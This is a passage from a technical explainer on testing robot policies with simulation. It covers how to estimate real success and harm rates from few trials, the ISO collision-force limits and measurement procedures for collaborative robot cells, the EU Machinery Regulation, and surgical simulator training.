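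Conditions also have to stay the same across trials. If the team updates the policy or changes the gripper, it has to restart the count unless it can show that the change does not affect the risk. The trials must also resemble the situations the robot will face in use, because 3,000 runs without a failure in straight arteries cannot rule out a high failure rate in sharply bent ones.

Finally, the test must be able to detect the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a study records none. Three thousand clean trials on a phantom that cannot bruise would provide no evidence about bruising, though they would be good evidence about dropped tools.

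### Choosing between designs in simulation

A team that can run only 50 real trials may still be able to use simulation to choose which design to test. The simulated success rates can all be too high or too low, as long as better designs score higher. In *DREAM* (2026), policies mostly did 7 to 14 points worse in a reconstructed scene than on the real robot, but the simulation still showed which policies did better.

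The eight versions of the retractor policy offer a way to check this. The correlation between their grasp rates in simulation and on the robot, listed earlier, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2 \sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}} \approx 0.29,$$

where *S* and *R* are the simulated and real rates and bars mark their averages. A value of 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship.

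Eight points are too few to estimate this correlation precisely. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with either a simulator that tends to rank designs backwards or one that ranks them well. Leaving out the version without a mask raises the correlation to 0.63. That version failed because of what the camera saw, so a team could reasonably ask how well the simulator ranks the others, but it should not report only the higher figure. The designs are also all variations of one policy, and a simulator could rank unrelated policies better or worse.

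The simulated scores have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If eight equally good policies each had 50 independent trials, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of almost 5 points, so the simulated ranking may be mostly noise. Real trials are expensive, but a few thousand simulated trials per design would have nearly removed this source of error.

A team choosing a design also needs to know how much real success it could lose by trusting the simulated ranking, which correlation doesn't directly measure. The best two designs in simulation were also the best two on the robot, but in reverse order, so choosing the simulated winner would have lowered real success by only 2 points. Mean maximum rank violation takes the size of such losses into account. For each design, it finds the largest difference in real success between that design and any other that the simulation ranked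 in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all designs. A perfect ranking scores zero. The retractor designs score 0.36, or 0.15 without the unmasked version.

### Surgical policies in generated video

In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, NVIDIA researchers and their colleagues (Zbinden, Nelson et al., 2025) tried ranking surgical policies in a learned simulator that generates video. They trained the simulator on recordings from a research da Vinci robot. It takes the first image of a real trial and the policy's next 12 movements, and generates the next 12 frames. The policy then reacts to the last generated frame, and the cycle repeats.

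The researchers compared six policies, which were half-trained and fully trained versions of three models. Each policy made ten real attempts at each of four tasks on a suture pad: picking up a needle, handing it from one arm to the other, passing it through the pad and tying a knot. The researchers simulated each attempt three times. Human raters and a second neural network scored the generated videos.

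Across the 24 combinations of policy and task, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72 and an average rank violation of 0.13 with human scoring, and 0.76 and 0.10 with automatic scoring. These results are encouraging, but each real rate comes from only ten attempts. Nine successes in ten, for example, are consistent with any long-run rate from 60% to 98%. This noise probably lowers the measured correlation, so the simulator may rank policies somewhat better than measured.

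The simulator overestimated success by 14 to 15 points on average. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. The error grew to 32.5 points when the researchers trained the simulator without recordings of failures. Liu and colleagues also warn that leaving out failures can make a simulator too optimistic.

Zbinden and colleagues also tested a policy on gallbladder tasks in pig tissue outside a living body. It succeeded in 7 of 9 real trials and 8 of 9 simulated ones. They rightly call this exploratory, because 7 successes in 9 trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 45% to 94%.

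A faster successor runs in real time, so a person or a policy can control it live. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, repeated the comparison with the same kinds of policies and tasks. The overall correlation was 0.70, only slightly lower than before, but it concealed large differences between tasks:

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success rates |
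|---|---|
| Passing the needle through the pad | 0.77 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.67 |
| Tying a knot | −0.24 |
| Handing over the needle | −0.39 |

Pooling the tasks can produce a high correlation because some tasks are harder than others in both simulation and reality, but that doesn't help a team choose a policy for tying knots. The faster simulator sometimes generates a made-up shape where a thread crosses itself, which is a serious fault in a knot-tying test. With only six policies per task, the negative correlations are very uncertain. But Gamazo Tejero and colleagues sensibly conclude that the faster simulator cannot yet replace the slower one for evaluating fine two-handed work.

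The new simulator also underestimated success by 12 points, whereas the old one overestimated it. A team therefore cannot measure the bias of one version and subtract it from the results of the next.

### Correcting simulation with paired trials

Once a team has chosen a design, simulation can also help estimate its real success rate from fewer real trials. The team runs the policy in *n* real situations and simulates the same situations, which gives *n* pairs of results. It then simulates *k* more situations of the same kind. The estimate is the average of the extra simulated results plus a correction, which is the average real result minus the average simulated result in the pairs.

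Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials (80%), 45 of the 50 matching simulations (90%), and 88% of 5,000 further simulations. The correction is 80% − 90%, or −10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 88% minus 10 points, or 78%. This is lower than the 80% measured in the real trials because the 50 situations were slightly easier than average, at least in simulation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version with a weight, β, for how far to trust the simulation:

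$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i).$$

*F* is a real result, *G* is its simulated partner and *G′* is one of the extra simulated results. If β is 0, the estimate uses only the real trials. If β is 1, it is the simple correction above. For a fixed weight, a simulator that is too optimistic by a constant amount causes no bias, because the same error appears in both sums and cancels. The variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter if the team repeated the whole experiment, is

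$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F-\beta G)}{n} + \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{k}.$$

The second term vanishes as the number of extra simulations grows, but the first depends on the number of real trials. Choosing β to make the total as small as possible gives

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

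where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results in the pairs. With unlimited simulation, the variance falls by ρ².

| Correlation between paired trials | Change in variance with the best weight | What 50 real trials are worth | Change in variance with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −9% | 55 | +40% |
| 0.6 | −36% | 78 | −20% |
| 0.9 | −81% | 263 | −80% |

The last column assumes that real and simulated results vary equally. With a weak simulator, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the simulation.

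This correlation is different from the one between designs. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time and policy B 60% of the time, in both simulation and reality, but chance alone determines which attempts fail. The simulator ranks the designs perfectly, but the correlation between paired trials is zero, so simulation doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. The 0.76 for the surgical video simulator therefore can't go into the variance formula. Neither can the 0.29 from the retractor study, which has no paired trials because it used different tool positions in simulation and on the robot.

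### Measured savings

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the SureSim method on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They made digital copies of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used 60 paired results at a time. They added 700 or more simulated objects and fixed the weight on the simulation at 1. They gave partial credit, for example when the arm gripped an object but failed to release it in the right place.

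| Policy and test | Correlation between paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | None |

With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the first two correlations would reduce the variance by 52% and 35%. SureSim saves less, partly because its weight is fixed and partly because it uses cautious intervals that remain valid for small samples. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from the optimally weighted method could miss the true value more often than they should, so some of that method's apparent advantage may come from intervals that are too narrow.

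The last row shows that the correlation depends on the test as well as the simulator. The fourth starting position was hard in both simulation and reality, so the simulator could predict lower scores there. Without that position, the robot did well almost everywhere, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining differences. This method is therefore likely to help less with a reliable robot than with a mediocre one.

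An optimistic simulator also limits how many real trials can be saved. The constant part of its optimism cancels out of the estimate, but the failures it misses weaken the correlation between simulated and real results. If a robot fails in 10% of real trials and 2% of simulated ones, the correlation between pass-or-fail results cannot exceed 0.43, even if every simulated failure matches a real one. The variance of the estimated failure rate then falls by at most 18%.

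Luo, Yang and colleagues found a similar range. The correlation was above 0.9 for the distance between a self-driving car and the nearest vehicle at intersections, and the variance fell by 83%. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. A learned correction raised that correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials could then replace 200 ordinary ones, but learning the correction had used another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five trials.

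Exact pairs are hard to make when nobody knows exactly where each object is. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking robot, they trained it on 5,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones, then applied it to 200 photographs of real scenes that the robot had not attempted. This reduced the variance compared with using the real runs alone. Their largest reduction, 38%, came from a driving test that used one simulation in place of real driving.

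The same idea could work for surgical phantoms. A team could photograph many retractor positions and run the robot in only some of them. But the photographs and the real trials must come from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet, and the gain would apply to the phantom, not to patients.

### Rare, severe events

These methods estimate averages and work poorly for severe events too rare to appear in the paired trials. If a robot causes serious harm once in 1,000 trials, 60 real trials have a 94% chance of containing no such event. If the matching simulations contain none either, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own harm rate. With a million extra simulations, an ordinary confidence interval would look very narrow, even though the real trials contained no harmful event to check the simulator's predictions against. SureSim's conservative intervals avoid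 this problem, but with 60 pairs they cannot exclude a harm rate of a few per cent.

A high correlation for ordinary success does not solve this, because a simulator may predict very well which grasps will slip and still have no model of a tearing vessel. Measuring the correlation for tears would require trials in which vessels tear, which the team lacks. Both papers by Luo and colleagues leave such extreme risks to other methods or future work.

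An alternative, called importance sampling, is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct the failure rate for the difference. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a very sharp bend in an artery, so a guidewire robot would meet about one such bend in 100 randomly chosen cases. A team could instead use phantoms with sharp bends in 50 of 100 trials. If the robot fails in 5 of those 50, its failure rate on sharp bends is about 10%, and they add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The team needs to know how common the bends are to calculate this. Testing more sharp bends also leaves fewer trials for ordinary arteries, so failures there become harder to measure.

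*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) used a learned model to choose conditions in which a real robot was likely to fail. The weights needed to correct for this choice were so uneven that, by a standard measure, 50 trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. Choosing conditions this way could still help with rare failures, but the low figure is a reason not to count all 50 as ordinary trials. The reported intervals also leave out uncertainty about the learned model.

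A team can also use simulation to find failures without estimating how common they are. For the guidewire robot, a search program could vary the bends, friction and wire stiffness to find the combinations with the highest tip force. The team would then build phantoms of the worst cases and test them. The simulator does not have to be accurate on average for this to work, because a false alarm wastes only a few phantom trials, and a single confirmed failure can justify changing the design. If the search finds nothing, the team still has no measured harm rate, and the limits from its clean real trials still apply.

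## Checking a factory cell before people work beside the robot

To find dangerous cases in a factory cell, engineers look for places where the robot could hit a worker or trap a hand. Safety bodies publish force and pressure limits for each region of a worker's body, whereas surgical teams have no agreed limit for the force on an artery wall. Engineers can test a robot against the published limits by letting it hit a spring-mounted plate instead of a person.

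A cell consists of the robot and its tools, workpieces, fixtures and safety devices. The integrator, the company that assembles the cell, usually builds a software model of it first.

### What engineers simulate and what they still have to measure

| Design question | What the simulation calculates | What to check on the installed cell |
|---|---|---|
| Can the arm reach every position? | The joint angles at each programmed position | Where the robot, tool and fixtures really stand |
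| Will it hit the equipment? | Whether any shapes overlap along the path | Cables, hoses and anything missing from the drawings |
| How long does a cycle take? | The time for the programmed movements | Delays from gripping, waiting and safety stops |
| How far does it travel after a stop signal? | Distance, from speed, load and a model of the brakes | Stopping time and distance with the real load |
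| How hard could it hit someone? | Force, from speed, mass and stiffness | Force and pressure at the likely contact points |

The first two questions depend mostly on geometry, and simulation answers them well if the drawings are right. Errors in stopping distance are more dangerous. Suppose a robot moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a sensor and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. It travels 0.3 metres. The worker, walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, covers another 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensor has to trigger when they are at least 1.1 metres apart. If the simulator uses a braking time of 0.3 seconds, it gives a distance of 0.89 metres, 21 centimetres too short. Worn brakes or a heavier workpiece could cause an error of this size.

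Safety stops can make simulated cycle times wrong. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a mock handling task for a UR10e, an arm designed for shared workspaces, with three hanging buckets standing in for human arms. When the robot stopped at every touch, the task took about 11.5 seconds in simulation and 14.5 in reality. The real buckets swung back and hit the robot again, so it stopped about 8 times, compared with 4.5 in simulation. The researchers warn against comparing these absolute numbers, but a production planner would have to compare them. The simulation correctly ranked the three ways of handling collisions that they tested.

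Engineers can also simulate contact forces while the layout is still cheap to change. *Quantifying injury risks of collaborative robots in a manufacturing cell* (2023) describes an assembly cell simulated in RobotStudio, design software from the robot maker ABB. The researchers listed hazardous events, calculated the force and pressure on different body regions for several robot arm paths, and used the results to propose safer paths and tasks.

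### ISO 10218-2:2025 and its limits

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with Part 1 for robot manufacturers and Part 2 for integrators. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and finds that the 2025 edition has much more detailed requirements for safety functions and new ones for cybersecurity. Part 1 excludes medical robots, so these requirements don't apply to the surgical systems described earlier.

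The 2025 edition of Part 2 absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. The specification's contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of the new standard, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The new edition also treats only applications as collaborative, not robots themselves, which is sensible because even a gentle arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

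Power and force limiting makes a robot safe to share space with by keeping the force and pressure of any contact below set limits. It is the only one of the specification's four methods that lets a robot bump into someone while running its own program. The others are stopping the robot when a person enters, keeping the robot a safe distance from the person, and having the worker guide the arm by hand.

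The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In a free impact, or transient contact, the person can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. The values below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 adopted DGUV's limits.

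| Body region | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, free impact | Pressure limit, clamping | Stiffness for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher limit | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140–210 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² | 35 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
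| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 360 N | 210 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 300 N | 190–220 N/cm² | 30 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 60 N/mm |

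The pressure limits also double in a free impact, except on the head. Although there are limits for the head, DGUV wants the layout to rule out head contact altogether. Fraunhofer's *Muster-Messprotokoll* (2021), a sample test record from the German research organisation, is stricter and sets the forehead's clamping limits at zero.

A robot has to meet both the force and the pressure limit. A 140-newton squeeze on the back of the hand exceeds the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre if the contact area is smaller than about 0.74 square centimetres. DGUV reports that pressure is usually the deciding limit in clamping, because tools and workpieces have edges. A simulator that represents the gripper as a smooth box will not show the pressure from those edges. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area allows twice the speed, but that holds only for the pressure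 limit. DGUV keeps the force limit for broad, padded contacts too, because a soft blow can still overload deeper tissue.

### How firm the limits are

The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. DGUV used the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The doubling for free impacts is an estimate based on two older papers.

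*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues) calls most of the ISO limits preliminary. The standards committees will consider newer impact tests on volunteers in the next revision, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* by IFA, the accident insurers' research institute. These tests may raise or lower the limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which sharp edges damaged clamped skin at loads below the ISO limits. Free impacts caused serious skin injuries only at 5 to 20 times the speed at which clamping did.

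### Calculating the force on a hand

ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with effective mass *m*_R, moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*_H at rest. The spring has stiffness *k* and represents the person's tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then has gone into the spring:

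$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Solving for the peak force gives

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}.$$

This is the same formula as for the steel part sliding into a stop, except that μ combines the two masses because the person can move. If the body part can't move, μ is the robot's mass.

Researchers disagree about how conservative the formula is. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, consider it very conservative because the specification assumes that the bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference because the force peaks before any rebound. They are right about the peak, but a real collision loses some energy before that point, so the formula is slightly conservative.

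Take a UR10e, which weighs about 30 kilograms. The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the payload, so an unloaded arm counts as 15 kilograms. Rustler and colleagues use 5.6 kilograms for a human arm and 75,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness of the back of the hand. This makes μ about 4.08 kilograms. At 0.6 metres per second the peak force is

$$F = 0.6 \times \sqrt{4.08 \times 75{,}000} \approx 332 \text{ N},$$

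which is above the 280-newton limit for a free impact. Now suppose the simulator assumes half the true stiffness. Force depends on the square root of stiffness, so the simulated force is √0.5, or 71%, of the true one.

| | True stiffness | Half the true stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force at 0.6 m/s | 332 N | 235 N |
| Highest speed within the 280 N limit | 0.51 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| True force at that speed | 280 N | 396 N |

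The simulator understates the force by 29%, so a movement that exceeds the limit appears to be within it. An integrator who used the simulator to choose the fastest permissible speed would install a robot that hits with 41% more force than the limit allows. This error is easy to make because physics engines often model contact as softer than it is.

The formula may exaggerate the effect of stiffness on a robot that reacts during contact. Under the formula, replacing a 75 N/mm test spring with a 25 N/mm one should reduce the force by 42%, but DGUV reports that changing springs altered the measured forces only slightly in practice. One possible reason is that the effective mass of many robots increases in softer contacts, as noted in IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022). IFA therefore recommends testing with at least one hard and one soft instrument.

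### The disputed robot mass

Half the moving mass is a crude estimate, because the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. If you push an outstretched arm along its length, it barely yields and acts like a heavy object. If you push it sideways, it swings away. A more accurate formula for the effective mass in direction *u* is

$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^{T} J M^{-1} J^{T} u},$$

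where *M* describes the inertia at the joints and *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

Benzi and colleagues say that the standard's rule often greatly overestimates the mass, which makes robots slower than they need to be. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments that found the rule incorrect. More seriously, the rule can also underestimate the mass. Zanella and colleagues point out that this happens in some postures, where the rule permits too much speed.

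Underestimating the robot's effective mass is most dangerous when the robot can clamp a person's hand. If the UR10e's true effective mass were 30 kilograms instead of 15, the force of a free impact would be only 8% higher, because the person's light arm would still move out of the way, but the force on a trapped hand would be 41% higher. Zanella and colleagues criticise the standard for using a lower force limit for clamping without changing the masses in the formula, and they recommend treating a trapped hand as immovable. A speed of 0.51 metres per second keeps a free impact with the UR10e within 280 newtons, but the robot must slow to 0.26 metres per second to stay within that force when the hand can't move. Keeping the peak below the 140-newton clamping limit would require 0.13 metres per second.

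The more accurate formula needs a good model of the robot's inertia, and an unrecorded payload makes the calculated mass too low. According to Thumm and colleagues, the 2024 final draft of the standard also included a simpler option that treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. By the formula, an arm with an effective mass of 30 kilograms moving at 0.25 metres per second would press a hand that cannot move with a force of 375 newtons.

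### Predicted and measured forces

Rustler and colleagues compared the formula with real collisions. They fixed a certified force gauge to a table and covered it with 30 millimetres of foam so that the robot's own safety controller wouldn't interrupt the test. They then drove the UR10e into the gauge 60 times at 0.4 metres per second and had the robot stop when its touch-sensitive skin detected contact. The readings averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44. They estimate that the forces without foam would average about 117 newtons, with a spread of 53.

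The formula predicted 175 newtons with the detailed effective mass and 210 newtons with a simpler mass rule. Both figures are above the measured average, so the researchers call the method conservative and argue that robots could safely move much faster than the standard's formula allows.

The averages support this, but the spread does not. If it is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, the results would be roughly as follows:

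| | With foam | Estimated without foam |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 98 N | 117 N |
| Impacts above the 140 N limit | 17%, or about 10 in 60 | 33%, or about 20 in 60 |
| Impacts above the predicted 175 N | 4% | 14% |
| Chance that three impacts in a row all stay below 140 N | 57% | 30% |

An average force below the limit is therefore not enough for the cell to pass. With a spread of 44 newtons, the average would have to be about 68 newtons or less for 95% of impacts to stay below 140 newtons. Three readings below the limit would also be weak evidence, as the three rabbit operations were.

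Rustler and colleagues attribute the spread partly to blows that missed the centre of the gauge and partly to variation in when the stop command took effect. Better alignment would remove the measuring error caused by off-centre blows, but the variation in stopping is part of how the robot behaves and would also affect a collision with a worker's hand.

It is also unclear whether 140 newtons is the right limit for these readings. DGUV allows a brief peak at the start of clamping to reach the free-impact limit of 280 newtons, and applies the 140-newton limit to the force that remains. Rustler and colleagues give one force per impact, which they call a maximum. If it is the initial peak, the 280-newton limit would apply and almost every impact would pass. A test report should give both the initial peak and the remaining force.

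Rustler and colleagues predicted the forces using the mass of a movable human arm, although the gauge was fixed to a table. Treating the gauge as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, raises the predictions to about 237 and 358 newtons, so the formula overestimates the average force by a factor of two or three. The robot's soft skin probably explains part of the difference, so a robot arm without that skin could hit harder than in these tests.

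For free impacts, the researchers filmed how far a bucket swung and calculated the force from its momentum. Assuming the contact lasted 20 milliseconds, they obtained 126 newtons at 0.4 metres per second, well below the predicted 190. But dividing momentum by contact time gives the average force, and the formula predicts the peak. If the force rises and falls smoothly, the peak is about 1.6 times the average, or 198 newtons. If the contact lasted 30 milliseconds, the peak would be 132 newtons. Because the result depends on an assumed contact time, this test can't show that the formula is conservative.

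### How to measure a collision

The European research project COVR published a step-by-step procedure for testing clamping, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021). The test instrument has a padded plate on a spring, with a force sensor behind it and a thin pressure-sensitive film on top. The spring and pad together imitate the body part at risk.

1. List every clamping situation from the risk assessment, with each tool, workpiece and safety setting that applies.
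2. Let the robot warm up for an hour and load the final program. Turn off any protective function that is not safety-rated, because it may not work when someone needs it.
3. Mount the instrument at the contact point on a support at least 20 times as stiff as its spring, facing the robot's direction of motion.
4. Back the robot up far enough to reach its programmed speed, then let it hit the instrument. Do this three times.
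5. Find the highest force in the first half-second and the highest force after that, and compare each with its own limit. Do the same for pressure, using the film's single peak reading for both periods. One reading above a limit fails the test.

DGUV recommends taking at least 1,000 force readings per second and filtering out vibrations above 100 hertz.

A flexible support can make the readings too low because it acts as a second spring. By the formula, the reading is about 2% too low if the support is 20 times as stiff as the instrument's spring, and 13% too low if it is only three times as stiff. The pad has a similar effect. IFA treats the usual 7-millimetre pad as a spring of about 130 N/mm, so a 75 N/mm spring with that pad behaves like a single spring of 48 N/mm and would read about 20% less than the bare spring. A simulation has to include the pad when it is compared with a measurement,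 or a correct simulator will appear to overestimate the force.

Peak readings also differ between manufacturers' gauges, typically by 5% to 10% when IFA applied the same load to each, according to *Testing the collision forces of a collaborative robot system* (2021). A reading of 135 newtons therefore can't establish that the force is below a limit of 140. Pressure films are also sensitive to temperature and humidity.

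IFA also reports that many real applications exceeded the limits because someone had set the robot's safety parameters incorrectly. A simulation with the intended settings would have passed all of these applications.

### Simulating many contacts and measuring a few

The main argument for simulation is the number of possible contacts. Suppose a risk assessment lists 30 places where a robot could trap a hand, and the robot uses two tools, each either empty or holding a part. That makes 120 cases. Testing each case three times takes 360 collisions, or 30 hours at five minutes per collision. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, so moving one waypoint could mean repeating all the tests. A computer can recalculate all 120 cases in minutes and can add thousands of positions between the 30 listed.

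*A model-based strategy for safety assessment of a robot arm* (2019) notes that detailed impact simulations cannot cover every possible contact in a robot's workspace. The simple formula is fast enough to check far more of them, but it leaves out the robot's reaction to the contact, which largely determines how long the force lasts when the robot clamps someone.

Measurement tests the machine that people will work beside, including its brakes, sharp edges and any wrong settings. In 2017 DGUV hoped that robot makers' simulation tools would eventually make measurements unnecessary, but no such tools existed yet. In 2026 Rustler and colleagues still expected that some measurements would always be needed before a robot goes into use. The evidence supports this, since their own predictions were off by tens of newtons even in a closely controlled setting.

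Measurement and simulation work best together. DGUV accepts measurements at a few selected contacts if the integrator has designed the cell and its paths well, and simulation is a good way to select them. An engineer can measure the contacts with the highest predicted forces, plus some predicted to be safe, because measuring only predicted failures would never reveal a false pass. If any measured force is well above its prediction, the engineer should not trust the simulation for unmeasured contacts.

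Engineers still need to repeat the validation after a program change, but simulation can show where forces have risen or new clamping points have appeared, so that they measure those places first. DGUV requires less for wear and repairs, where the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements can be enough.

A robot that runs a learned policy is harder to test in this way, because COVR's procedure relies on a fixed program with known contact points. If the policy chooses a new path each time, the engineer can learn little about the next path from three collisions at one point. The engineer can instead test at the highest speed and force that the safety controller permits, whatever the policy commands. Thumm and colleagues propose a separate program that calculates where the robot and the person could be next and slows the arm if a contact could injure someone. This program needs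 sensors that track the person with a known maximum error.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer or integrator who places a new cell on the European market must comply with the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, current consolidated version, 2026), which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Cells placed on the market before that date stay under the Directive. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists the corrected date.

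The Regulation sets general health and safety requirements, including some for software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, and leaves details such as force limits to standards. Under the Directive, a company that followed the harmonised European versions of ISO 10218 could presume it met the legal requirements those standards covered. Under the new Regulation, a standard has this effect only once the European Commission has listed it. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group, show that the Commission was still preparing its first list in April 2026. An integrator should check whether ISO 10218-2:2025 is on the list before relying on it for legal compliance.

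Some machines also need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work. According to the same minutes, this assessment is compulsory for products in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I. Manufacturers of products in Part B can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026). Without this change, machines with AI safety functions, such as a vision system that detects people, would have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into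 the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply to such systems.

The amendment did not move the January start date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine-tool makers and other industry groups asked the Commission to delay the cybersecurity rules until December 2027. EUROGIP mentioned no such delay in its August account, so integrators should plan for January.

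The Regulation also affects later changes to a cell. ABB tells its customers that a "substantial modification" makes a machine legally new, so it needs new risk and conformity assessments. A company that plans to retrain a robot's policy or raise its speed should find out beforehand whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

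## Rehearsing surgeons on simulated patients

An error in a surgical training simulator reaches patients through the habits surgeons form while practising on it. Researchers have studied simulator training in randomized trials, including one that measured how much force trainees later applied with a real robot.

### Practice at the console

A trainee sits at a console, moves the same kind of hand controls that drive the robot, and watches simulated instruments follow. The program scores each attempt on time and on errors such as dropped objects, colliding instruments and excessive force. *Assessing effectiveness and skill transferability in multi-platform simulated training* (Liu, Burr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. Beginners learn the camera and controls in virtual reality, then move on to suturing and knot-tying. Later stages rely more on dry labs, which use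 synthetic models, and wet labs, which use animal tissue or cadavers.

Some surgical simulators model very little physics. *The value of collision feedback in robotic surgical skills training* (Postema, Hardon and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable one in which the trainee moves marbles between bowls. The physics engine moves only the marbles, while the instruments follow the trainee's hands. The program counts an overlap between an instrument and a bowl as a collision but doesn't stop the instrument. Once the grasper holds a marble, the program switches off the marble's physics, so squeezing harder has no effect. A trainee who lets go too late can push the marble through the bowl. These simplifications are reasonable for teaching someone to steer two instruments, but trainees can't learn about grip force this way.

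Surgeons who train on simulated tissue that is too soft can learn to pull too hard on real tissue. Most da Vinci robots in use give the surgeon no sense of touch, so surgeons judge force by watching how far tissue deforms. For example, a trainee might learn to stretch a fold of tissue by 10 millimetres. If the simulated tissue resists with 0.15 newtons per millimetre, that takes 1.5 newtons. If the patient's tissue resists with 0.3 newtons per millimetre, the same stretch takes 3 newtons but looks the same on the screen. The newer da Vinci 5 can feed some of the force back to the surgeon's hands, which might reveal the difference.

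Simulated tissue that can't tear or bleed could also give trainees false confidence. A trainee who pulls too hard can still finish the exercise, perhaps faster than a more careful colleague, and get a good score.

### Measuring force after training

Researchers in Dresden tested whether simulator training leads to rougher handling. They recruited 87 medical students and first-year surgical residents with no formal experience of robotic surgery. Everyone first did four tasks on a real da Vinci Xi, using synthetic models on a platform that measured force. The researchers then randomly assigned them to train on either the da Vinci simulator or the real robot, using the results of the first tasks to keep the groups similar.

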